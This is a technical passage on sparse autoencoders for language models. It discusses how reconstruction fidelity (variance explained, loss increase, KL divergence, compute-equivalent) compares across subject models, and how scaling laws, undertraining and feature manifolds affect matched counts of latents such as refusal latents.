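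Later that year, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied the measure to GPT-4, splicing in an autoencoder with 16 million latents five-sixths of the way through the model. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation, but the spliced model's loss matched that of a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This single 2024 result is not a guide to current autoencoders, but it remains the clearest published case in which the two scales create opposite impressions of the same autoencoder.

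The compute-equivalent is easy to calculate if loss follows a simple power law, $L(C) = aC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute. If $C'$ is the compute that would produce the spliced model's loss, then

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L}{L + \Delta\text{CE}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the intact model's loss. Take $\alpha = 0.05$ and two models that a researcher has matched at a ΔCE of 0.1 nats:

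| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact loss | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ΔCE | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss recovered, if the ablated loss is 12 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Compute-equivalent | 52% | 38% |

Splicing undoes a considerably larger share of model B's training than of model A's, although loss recovered is slightly higher for B. B's autoencoder would have to reduce ΔCE to 0.067 to reach a compute-equivalent of 52%. Under this law, the compute-equivalent depends only on the ratio of ΔCE to the intact loss, so matching models on it means allowing the better model a smaller increase in loss.

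The same law shows how the two GPT-4 figures can both be right. Cutting compute to a tenth raises the loss by only 12%. For a model with an intact loss of 2.0, that is an increase of 0.24 nats. If the ablated loss is 12, the loss recovered would be 97.6%.

Nanda's worry about precision is justified, because the exponent $1/\alpha$ magnifies small errors. If $\alpha$ were 0.04 for model A and 0.06 for model B, both compute-equivalents would be 44%. The results also depend on the form of the scaling law. Many scaling laws include a floor, a loss that no amount of compute can remove. With a floor of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.1 for the rest of the loss, the compute-equivalents become 61% and 39%.

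### Nine models with one recipe

Delisle and Tan also measured ΔCE for the nine models whose content FVU they reported, using the same kind of standard autoencoder and again with bypass.

| Subject model | Intact loss | ΔCE | ΔCE as a share of intact loss | ΔCE with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.54 | 0.176 | 3.9% | 0.175 |
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 2.0% | 0.074 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 0.159 | 4.0% | 0.147 |
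| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.108 | 3.4% | 0.097 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.11 | 0.089 | 2.9% | 0.084 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 8.0% | 0.213 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 2.8% | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 3.3% | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 4.6% | 0.065 |

The Pythia series gives a rough compute-equivalent without a fitted scaling law. Spliced Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than intact Pythia-1.4B at 3.190, so splicing cancels the whole benefit of making the model five times as large. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size, and the compute-equivalent of spliced Pythia-6.9B is just under a fifth. It may be lower, since a better choice of model size could reach the same loss with less compute. Interpolating between the intact models gives spliced Pythia-1.4B a compute-equivalent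 of roughly 70% of its original compute. Its ΔCE is a little under half that of Pythia-6.9B, which does not show how wide the gap in compute is. With an ablated loss of 12, even Pythia-6.9B would have a loss recovered of 97%.

GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B happen to have almost the same ΔCE, 0.08 nats, although their intact losses differ by more than 1 nat. The increase is 2.0% of the intact loss for GPT-2 and 2.8% for Gemma. If a power law with an exponent of 0.05 held for both, their compute-equivalents would be 67% and 58%. We don't know whether one does, because the models come from different developers, who used different data and architectures. Compute-equivalents are most reliable within a series such as Pythia, where the smaller models supply the reference points.

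The bypass column shows that massive activations affect ΔCE as well as variance explained. Bypass cut ΔCE by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, moving it from sixth lowest in the table to lowest, and by 11% or less in every other model. Much of the loss increase in Qwen therefore came from the way standard autoencoders handle one dominant direction. A researcher who matched Qwen to another model on ΔCE with standard autoencoders would compensate for that problem, perhaps with a wider dictionary, and the extra latents would raise the count.

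### Test text and splice point

Cross-entropy is an average per token, and models divide text into tokens differently. On 256 sequences per model, Delisle and Tan scored 17,558 predictions for GPT-2 and 18,097 for Gemma, about 3% more. The gap could be larger for code or for languages that one tokenizer handles badly. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens removes this difference.

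The choice of text also determines which errors show up in the average loss. If a model refuses something once in 10,000 tokens and splicing adds 5 nats to the loss there, the average rises by only 0.0005 nats, too little to affect a match. Short passages can also leave out behaviour that depends on a long context. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages throughout and acknowledged that these might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

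ΔCE can depend more on the depth of the splice than on the quality of the autoencoder. In *ScopeSAE*, it ranged from 0.070 nats at layer 3 to 0.389 at layer 15, the last layer, with the same model, data and type of autoencoder. Researchers usually compare models at the same fraction of their depth, as Delisle and Tan did with the middle layer. This avoids the worst mismatches, but models with different numbers of layers may not perform the same computations at the halfway point.

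### When splicing lowers the loss

ΔCE can be negative, in which case loss recovered and the compute-equivalent both exceed 100%. In October 2026, *ScopeSAE* reported a negative ΔCE for all four models it tested, including −0.20 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 64 active latents and −1.15 on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with 32.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already found loss recovered above 100% at one attention layer of Gemma-7B in 2024, although the paper presents the effect as new. They attributed it to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's pretraining data. Replacing the activation at that layer with its mean could also lower the loss, so the improvement did not require the autoencoder to have found anything useful.

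Unlike ordinary splicing, the new method chooses a layer separately for each token. For each candidate layer, it computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation would most raise the probability of the next token. It then picks the layer whose activation contributes most along that direction, after adjusting for scale. A single autoencoder learns to reconstruct the chosen activations, and splicing replaces only those.

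Choosing a layer this way requires knowing the next token, so the choice could leak that token. The controls address this concern well. Using the model's own top prediction instead of the true next token gave a ΔCE of −0.206, compared with −0.197 using the true token. Layer choice alone also doesn't explain the negative ΔCE, since applying the same rule to ordinary single-layer autoencoders gave +0.081.

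The paper's explanation is that the autoencoder discards parts of the activation that are perpendicular to the gradient, and that losing them sharpens the prediction. To test this, the researchers split the SAE residual into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back to the reconstruction. The perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33 nats, and the parallel part lowered it by 0.11. This is good evidence that the perpendicular part hurts prediction in this setting, but not that it is irrelevant, because adding back something irrelevant would have left the loss unchanged. A gradient describes the effect of small changes only, and this residual is large, with about a quarter of the squared length of the normalised activation.

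In a second experiment, retraining the decoder to bring the spliced model's output probabilities closer to the intact model's changed ΔCE from −0.20 to +0.07. The paper treats this as evidence for its explanation, but ΔCE should move closer to zero under any explanation, because a spliced model with the same outputs as the intact one must have the same loss.

The most informative result is the breakdown by whether the intact model's top prediction was correct. ΔCE was −0.44 on tokens where it was correct and +0.14 where it was wrong, so splicing makes the model more confident in its existing predictions. This lowers the average loss if the model is right often enough, and these figures imply that it was right on about 59% of tokens. The extra confidence might help because the test text did not suit the models. All four were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests,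 while the test text came from the web. Testing the base models would help to separate this possibility from the paper's explanation. It would also help to sharpen the intact model's output probabilities directly, without an autoencoder, and measure how much of the improvement this reproduces.

Whatever the cause, a lower ΔCE did not indicate higher fidelity here. The new autoencoder's KL divergence from the intact model was 495, against 109 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. These figures are probably totals over 512-token passages, which would make them about 0.97 and 0.21 nats per token. A researcher matching on ΔCE would rate the new autoencoder above a perfect reconstruction, although it changes the model's predictions several times as much as the ordinary one does.

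## Do the two measures give the same match?

Matching on variance explained often pairs different autoencoders than matching on loss increase. A reconstruction error lowers variance explained according to its size, whatever its direction, but it raises the loss according to how strongly the subject model responds to a change in that direction. The two measures agree fairly well among similar autoencoders for one model but much less well across models, where agreement matters for a matched comparison.

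### Size and sensitivity

Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the reconstruction error on one token, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. To first order, splicing changes the loss by

$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx g^\top e$$

In this approximation, an error perpendicular to the gradient leaves the loss unchanged, however large it is, and an error that points against the gradient lowers the loss. Squared error, $e^\top e$, depends only on the size of the error, not its direction.

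Gradients differ between tokens, so these first-order effects partly cancel over a long text. KL divergence gives a clearer view of what remains. Because it is never negative, it has no first-order term and grows with the square of a small error. Let $V$ be the total variance of the activations and $h_i$ the model's sensitivity to errors along direction $i$, with $w_i$ again that direction's share of the variance. With suitably chosen directions, and treating sensitivity as the same on every token,

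$$\text{KL} \approx \frac{V}{2}\sum_i w_i\,h_i\,\text{FVU}_i, \qquad \text{FVU} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{FVU}_i$$

Both sums weight each direction by its variance, but KL also weights it by the model's sensitivity in that direction. The two measures are guaranteed to rank autoencoders the same way only if the model is equally sensitive in every direction. A hypothetical example with two directions and a total variance of 100 shows how much the measures can differ.

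| | Autoencoder P | Autoencoder Q |
|---|---|---|
| FVU along direction 1 (99% of variance, sensitivity 0.01) | 0% | 2% |
| FVU along direction 2 (1% of variance, sensitivity 1) | 50% | 10% |
| Total FVU | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| KL | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Q has four times the FVU of P and a quarter of the KL. Training on squared error favours P because almost all the variance lies in direction 1. Even equal error and equal L0 would not show that two reconstructions preserve the same information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves that each can preserve a linear readout that the other distorts.

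### Random errors of the same size

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the direction of an autoencoder's errors matters. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's output probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, measured by KL divergence. Reconstructions also tend to be shorter than the originals, but changing only the length of the activations had almost no effect, so the autoencoders seemed to make errors in unusually harmful directions.

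Lee and Heimersheim replied later that year in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), confirming the measurement but disputing the baseline. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead created errors by taking the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and scaling it to the length of the autoencoder's error. These errors generally changed the output about as much as the reconstructions did. At layer 6 the match was close for autoencoders of several sparsities, but at other layers it varied considerably.

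The reply removes most of the reason to think that autoencoder errors are especially harmful. Errors of the same size can still differ severalfold in their effect, which is the finding that matters for matching. The reply also suggests that GPT-2 is, on average, more sensitive in the directions along which its activations vary most. If that holds generally, the invented case above is extreme, and squared error is a better guide to loss than the algebra alone implies.

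### How training changes the relation

The two measures usually give the same match within a family of similar autoencoders. Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed, varied only the width, and found that both KL and ΔCE followed a clean power law in squared error. However, the curve depended on the type of autoencoder. For GPT-2 small with an L0 of 128, TopK autoencoders gave a lower loss than other designs at the same squared error. A researcher who used TopK for one subject model and ReLU for the other could match the autoencoders on squared error and still find a difference in loss caused by their designs.

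The training objective matters even more. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on the subject model's output instead of its activations. Their end-to-end method splices in the reconstruction during training and minimises the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, along with a sparsity penalty. A second version also penalises differences between the spliced and intact models' activations at later layers. They compared three autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 small with similar loss increases:

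| What training tries to reproduce | ΔCE | L0 | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| Final output | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| Final output and later activations | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 |

The first two have almost the same ΔCE, but the first activates two and a half times as many latents per token. The autoencoder trained on output alone also reconstructed activations much worse at layer 6 and every later layer. Its latents pointed in more distinct directions than the standard autoencoder's, which suggests that it split features less. A feature count could therefore differ between the two even though they describe the same layer of the same model.

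Lee and Heimersheim's experiments help explain how a poor reconstruction can change the model's output so little. When they varied the length of the end-to-end autoencoders' errors, KL stayed low until the length reached about 50, then rose sharply. Two activations at that layer are on average about 82 apart, so an error of 50 is large, but it lies mostly in directions that hardly affect the output.

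A small amount of end-to-end training can lower ΔCE substantially. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained autoencoders on squared error, then added KL to the objective for the last 25 million tokens. This cut ΔCE by 20% to 50%. More than half of the benefit came from a very restricted change to the autoencoder's weights (a rank-2 update), so much of the original ΔCE probably came from a simple, correctable error rather than from missing features. On benchmarks of how well latents isolate known concepts, some scores rose and others fell.

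This is a practical problem for anyone who uses published autoencoders. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a few of the autoencoders they released for Google's Gemma 3 models in this way. If a researcher matched one of these on loss with an ordinary autoencoder for another model, the ordinary one would need extra latents to make up for not being fine-tuned.

### A test on Pythia

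The most direct test of whether the measures agree between models comes from a February 2026 research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*. Its author trained 36 TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, at three depths and with $k$ ranging from 8 to 256. Each autoencoder had 32 latents per activation dimension and was trained on 10 million tokens. The author measured variance explained and loss on 200 held-out sequences of 256 tokens.

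The log uses its own loss score, $1 - \Delta\text{CE}/\text{CE}_{\text{intact}}$. The score is 1 if splicing leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if splicing doubles it. Unlike loss recovered, it involves no ablation. The table gives the results for the middle layers with $k = 8$.

| | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | Pythia-410M, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.807 | 0.961 |
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
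| Variance per token | 227 | 4,131 |
| Loss score (95% interval) | 0.340 (0.169 to 0.469) | 0.235 (0.050 to 0.382) |
| ΔCE as a share of intact loss | 66% | 76.5% |

The larger model's autoencoder looks far better by variance explained but worse by the loss score. The two measures disagreed in the same way in the middle layers at all six values of $k$, although the gap in the loss score shrank from 0.106 at $k = 8$ to between 0.017 and 0.037 at $k = 32$ and above.

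According to the log, variance explained is high because the larger model's variance is 18 times the smaller one's, while its squared error is less than 4 times as large. Much of that variance probably lies in a single direction, as in the models that Delisle and Tan studied. Cosine similarity is proposed in the log as a more robust measure of reconstruction, but the results there don't clearly support this. In a smaller sweep that added Pythia-160M, each of the three measures was highest for a different model at $k = 8$: variance explained for Pythia-410M, cosine similarity for Pythia-160M, and the loss score for Pythia-70M.

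The two measures would give very different matches between Pythia-410M and Pythia-70M. Pythia-410M's autoencoder explains 96.1% of the variance with 8 active latents, while Pythia-70M's explains only 92.2% with 64. Matching on variance explained would therefore pair 8 active latents in the larger model with more than 64 in the smaller, whereas matching on the loss score would pair those 8 with fewer than 8.

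The log also includes estimates of how many active latents each model needs to reach a set loss score. In the middle layers, Pythia-70M needed about 71 active latents for a score of 0.85 and about 117 for 0.90, while Pythia-410M needed about 98 and 188. In the early layers, Pythia-410M needed 1.4 times as many as Pythia-70M for a score of 0.85 and 1.7 times as many for 0.90.

These results are weak evidence about model size because the main sweep has only two models and each autoencoder comes from a single training run. The intervals for the two loss scores at $k = 8$ overlap heavily. The sign is the same at all six values of $k$, but this is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because all six use the same two models and the same test text. The late-layer results are even harder to interpret, since layer 5 is the last layer of Pythia-70M while layer 20 of Pythia-410M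 has three more after it.

The choice of loss score also affects the ranking, because dividing by the intact loss gives the better model a worse score for the same ΔCE. The intact losses are not in the log, but if they are similar to those Delisle and Tan measured for the Pythia series, ΔCE at $k = 8$ would be about 3.0 nats for Pythia-70M and between 2.4 and 3.0 for Pythia-410M. A researcher who matched on ΔCE in nats might then find no conflict with variance explained. The relative score is still a reasonable choice, because under a simple power law it ranks models in the same order as the compute-equivalent.

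Undertraining is the most serious problem. At $k = 8$, only about 13% of Pythia-70M's latents and 12% of Pythia-410M's ever activated on the test text. The author later retrained the middle-layer autoencoders with $k = 32$ on 100 million tokens, ten times as many as before:

| Training tokens | Loss score, Pythia-70M | Loss score, Pythia-410M | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.731 | 0.714 | 62% and 50% |
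| 100 million | 0.898 | 0.920 | 95% and 94% |

The order reversed, with the larger model now having the better loss score. Its score exceeded 0.90 with 32 active latents, although the original sweep had estimated that it would need 188. The estimates of how many latents each model needs therefore reflect short training more than the models themselves. Some models may also be harder to reconstruct for other reasons, but this sweep cannot separate those reasons from undertraining.

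The conflict was largest at $k = 8$, but the author trained only the Pythia-70M autoencoder for longer there, in a run of 50 million tokens. Its loss increase fell from 66% of the intact loss to 33%, while variance explained rose only from 0.807 to 0.863. Variance explained can therefore change little while the loss is still improving quickly, so two autoencoders matched on variance explained may be at very different stages of training.

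### Fidelity and the effects of latents

Counting latents assumes that they behave as separate units, and agreement between the two measures would not show that they do. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested how well the effects of individual latents predict their combined effect. For each prompt, they removed different subsets of the 16 most active latents from the activation and recorded how each removal changed a behaviour, such as the model's preference for the correct form of a verb. They then fitted a model that adds up the latents' individual effects and tested it on held-out subsets.

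In October 2026 Ma and colleagues reported a comparison of six autoencoders at layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B, with 1,800 measurements for each of three behaviours. FVU was almost unrelated to the additive model's errors. Its correlation with how often the additive model got the direction of a change wrong was between −0.11 and −0.01, so better reconstruction did not go with better prediction. Its correlation with how far the subset chosen by the additive model fell short of the best one was between 0.005 and 0.03. Their own measure, the share of the variation in behaviour that an additive model cannot explain, had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with the first kind of error and 0.20 to 0.24 with the second.

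The comparison with Ma and colleagues' own measure is weaker evidence than it looks, because that measure and the errors it predicts come from the same fitted model. The experiment also left the SAE residual in place throughout, so a poor reconstruction could not directly damage the behaviour. Still, the near-zero correlations for FVU mean that a researcher comparing autoencoders for one layer of one model could not use FVU to pick the one whose latents have the most separable effects. Ma and colleagues did not test whether ΔCE would do better.

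### When the pairing changes

The earlier approximation gives a condition for the two measures to agree. Let $\bar{h}$ be the model's average sensitivity over the directions in which the autoencoder errs, weighted by the squared error in each. Then

$$\frac{\text{KL}}{\text{FVU}} \approx \frac{V\,\bar{h}}{2}$$

Two autoencoders with the same FVU have the same KL only if this ratio is the same for both. A researcher can calculate the ratio directly for any autoencoder, using ΔCE instead of KL when matching on ΔCE.

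For the nine standard autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained with the same recipe, ΔCE divided by total FVU ranges from 1.2 in Gemma-2-9B to about 310 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of this spread comes from the dominant direction. ΔCE divided by content FVU, which leaves that direction out, still varies more than fourfold, from 0.35 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to 1.56 in Pythia-70M. Three pairs from their results, each closely matched on one measure, show the consequences.

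| Pair | Total FVU | Content FVU | ΔCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.0083 and 0.0086 | 0.255 and 0.227 | 0.089 and 0.108 |
| GPT-2 and Pythia-160M | 0.0044 and 0.0103 | 0.141 and 0.149 | 0.081 and 0.159 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.0083 and 0.0467 | 0.255 and 0.208 | 0.089 and 0.089 |

For the first pair, the choice of measure makes a modest difference. For the second, a researcher matching on content FVU would accept the two autoencoders even though one damages its model's predictions twice as much as the other. For the third, a researcher matching on total FVU would reject the pair even though the loss increases are identical. The researcher would then have to make Llama's autoencoder worse or Gemma's better, which would change the count.

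Where the activations come from can have the same effect. As Conmy noted, splicing raises the loss most in the residual stream, but McDougall and colleagues found that FVU is roughly similar for autoencoders on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Matching an MLP autoencoder in one model with a residual-stream autoencoder in another on FVU would therefore leave a large gap in loss.

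The choice of measure is least likely to matter when both autoencoders have the same design, L0 and training objective, are trained on the same kind of site, and have trained until both measures stopped improving. Even then, the subject models can differ in how much their loss rises for a given FVU, as GPT-2 and Pythia-160M seem to. If the ratio of ΔCE to FVU is twice as high in one model, an exact match on FVU leaves that model with twice the loss increase.

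## Why is equal fidelity harder to reach in some models?

The same fidelity target can require a wider dictionary, more active latents or longer training for one subject model than for another. There are at least five possible causes, and each requires a different response from the researcher. Each response changes the count differently.

| Cause | What the researcher has to increase | Likely effect on the count |
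|---|---|---|
| The model represents more features | Width, and L0 if more features are active per token | Rises, partly from new features and partly from splitting |
| Variation is spread over many directions | L0, because extra width helps little | May fall, because denser autoencoders tend to split features less |
| Features are curved or multidimensional | Width | Can rise without any new features |
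| The text is broader | Width | Safety-related latents compete with more topics, so the count falls if width stays the same |
| The autoencoder is undertrained | Training tokens | Rises if the researcher adds width instead |

### One recipe, many models

The differences in difficulty can be large. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on 30 kinds of representation from language, text-embedding and image models. They used the same widths (8,192 and 16,384 latents) and the same values of $k$, the number of active latents (32, 64 and 128), for each. At width 16,384 and $k = 32$, the residuals (lower is better) on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, ranged from 0.16 for a text-embedding model to 0.41 for an image model. The residuals for the six language models were much closer together. The table gives them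 at the same width for COCO and for a second set of captions, CC3M.

| Subject model | COCO, $k = 32$ | CC3M, $k = 32$ | CC3M, $k = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.263 | 0.360 | 0.318 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.266 | 0.355 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.275 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.262 | 0.318 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.278 | 0.304 | 0.273 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.272 | 0.305 | 0.274 |

The two Qwen models are the hardest to reconstruct on COCO and the easiest on CC3M, so difficulty depends on the text as well as the model. On COCO, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-4B have almost the same residual with 32 active latents. On CC3M, the Gemma autoencoder does worse with 64 active latents than the Llama one does with 32, so to match them a researcher would have to give Gemma's autoencoder more than 64 active latents or a wider dictionary.

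Raising L0 reduces the residual more than increasing the width does. For the six language models on COCO, doubling $k$ from 32 to 64 cut the residual by 13% to 17%, while doubling the width cut it by 4% to 5%.

These residuals are a rough guide to the residuals for individual tokens. For the language models, Bangachev and colleagues averaged the middle layer's activations over all the tokens in a caption and scaled the result to unit length. This average probably mixes more features than a single token's activations do.

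### Larger subject models

Model size is the best-documented reason that equal fidelity is harder to reach in some models. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. With $k$ fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their scaling exponent was also worse, so error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened.

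If reconstruction error falls more slowly with width in one model than in another, the gap between the widths they need grows as the target gets stricter. Suppose the error falls as $n^{-0.20}$ in a small model and as $n^{-0.15}$ in a large one, where $n$ is the width, or number of latents. Halving the error then takes 32 times as many latents in the small model and about 100 times as many in the large one.

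The tables from Bangachev and colleagues allow a partial check because they include 14 pairs made up of a smaller and a larger version of the same model. With 16,384 latents and $k = 32$, the larger version had the larger residual in 11 pairs on COCO, 12 on CC3M and 10 on Visual Genome. However, most of these pairs are image or embedding models. In the three pairs of language models, compared on three datasets each, the larger version had the larger residual in only four of nine cases. These language models have about 1 to 4 billion parameters, which may be too narrow a range to show the effect.

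Larger models may need more latents to reach the same fidelity because they represent more features. But Gao and colleagues held $k$ fixed, so their result could also mean that larger models have more features active on each token. The extra latents would then compensate for having too few active at once, perhaps by representing common combinations of features with a single latent.

Another of their results suggests that the number of active features matters. Tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, which they attribute to later positions carrying more features. The total number of features cannot explain this difference, because the subject model and the dictionary are the same at every position.

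### A scaling law with a floor

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the error depends on width $n$ and on $k$ in GPT-4:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

Here $L$ is the FVU, measured after scaling every activation to unit length.

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second, called the irreducible loss, does not depend on width. For $k = 32$, the formula becomes

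$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

According to this fit, no dictionary with 32 active latents can explain more than about 80% of the variance, however wide it is. The table gives the predicted FVU for other settings.

| Width | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ | $k = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

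An autoencoder with 131,072 latents, 256 of them active, reaches an FVU of 0.30, and so does one with 128 times as many latents, 32 of them active. Both would meet a target of 70% variance explained, but there is little reason to expect them to contain the same number of latents for refusal. Matching fidelity therefore leaves that number largely undetermined unless the researcher also decides whether to reach the target with more latents or with more active ones.

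The floor on reconstruction error can make a fidelity target unreachable at a given $k$. Each doubling of $k$ lowers GPT-4's floor by only about 6%, so lowering it to 0.15 would require a $k$ of almost 900. The formula may not hold at that value, since Gao and colleagues expect it to apply only while $k$ is small compared with the dimension of the activations. If another model had a lower floor, a researcher could match the two at 85% variance explained only by giving GPT-4's autoencoder a far higher L0.

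Gao and colleagues inferred the floor on reconstruction error from a fitted curve, and no theorem requires it. They did not expect a floor at first, because a wide enough dictionary could in principle place a latent near every possible activation and reconstruct them all, but including one made the fit substantially better. They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of them close to noise.

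When autoencoders were trained on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, their error fell with width at an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same number of dimensions. Halving the error by width alone would take about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and more than 30 million times as many for the noise. If a model's activations contained noise like this, the error from it would look irreducible at any practical width.

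Later work supports the general form of the law more than its constants. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) adopts the same formula, including the floor, but notes that Gao and colleagues fitted it at a single layer. It studies how the law changes from layer to layer with the geometry of the activations. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) holds sparsity fixed and adds the variety of the training activations as another influence on the error. A researcher can reasonably expect diminishing returns to width in any model, but should not use GPT-4's floor of 0.20 to predict another model's.

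### Variation spread over many directions

A TopK autoencoder works well when a few latents can account for most of each activation. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, proved how badly it does in the opposite case. In their simplified setting, part of the activation varies randomly and evenly over $m$ perpendicular directions. The dictionary contains exactly those directions, so it has nothing left to learn. The expected share of the variation that the $k$ largest components capture is at most

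$$\frac{k}{m}\,\bigl(2\ln(2m) + 2\bigr)$$

If $k$ stays fixed while $m$ grows, this share approaches zero. For $k = 32$, the bound is 55% with $m = 1{,}000$ directions and 7% with 10,000. The bound is loose, and calculating the expected share directly gives about 20% and 3%. To capture a constant share, $k$ has to grow almost in proportion to $m$.

The theorem does not cover dictionaries with more latents than directions, where the extra latents could point between those directions. The experiment with Gaussian noise suggests these extra latents would help very little, so the researcher has to raise L0 for this kind of variation.

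Real activations are far from evenly spread, but some models come closer than others. In Delisle and Tan's Pythia results, the largest components leave much more of the content variance unexplained in the 6.9B model than in the 70M one. Some features are also active too often to suit a sparse code. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found two latents that tracked position in the passage, one active on about 40% of tokens and the other on about 35%. Whenever such a latent is active, it takes up one of the $k$ places.

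*A is for Absorption* found more feature splitting in sparser autoencoders, so raising L0 for a model whose activations are harder to reconstruct could reduce the number of latents per feature. Widening the dictionary usually increases that number. The same difference in difficulty could therefore bias the count in either direction, depending on whether the researcher raised L0 or widened the dictionary.

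Ma, Liang and colleagues studied what remains when the spread-out part is lost. If a behaviour usually comes with a stock word, that word can have a stable direction of its own, which a sparse code keeps easily. They tested latents that responded more to reasoning text than to other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these latents activated when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. A count of refusal latents might similarly include latents that respond to phrases such as "I can't help with that" while missing more diffuse activity behind the decision to refuse.

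### Curved and multidimensional features

Some features may need several dimensions. For example, a model could represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers call such a feature a feature manifold. An autoencoder can represent the circle with a few latents that act as axes, or with dozens that each cover a short arc.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analysed when training would favour the second option. They treat the $N$ latents as a budget to divide among features. Suppose feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$, and $n_i$ latents reduce its loss to $L_i(n_i)$. If each latent serves one feature, and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, training has to minimise

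$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent is enough to represent each feature. Widening the dictionary then adds features in order of frequency, and $N$ latents represent $N$ features.

A manifold changes this because it can keep absorbing latents. Suppose that feature frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the total loss equally wherever it went, which gives $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

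$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common feature was a manifold, but it took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A researcher who had to widen a dictionary to match such a model would mostly get finer divisions of features the autoencoder had already found.

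The evidence suggests that real autoencoders mostly avoid using many latents to represent a single feature. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on artificial manifolds. The autoencoders could use at least 10,000 latents to represent a hollow sphere in six to eight dimensions, with $\beta$ around 0.05. But when the feature also varied in strength, as features in real models do, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. A two-dimensional feature would then account for about four latents, which still inflates a feature count, but only by a small factor.

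If many latents covered one manifold, their directions would be very similar. In Gemma Scope autoencoders for the middle of Gemma-2-2B, few latents had a near-duplicate. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the dictionary that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, those neighbours never activated. Inception-v1, an image model, had many more near-duplicates, although these might just be copies of the same latent.

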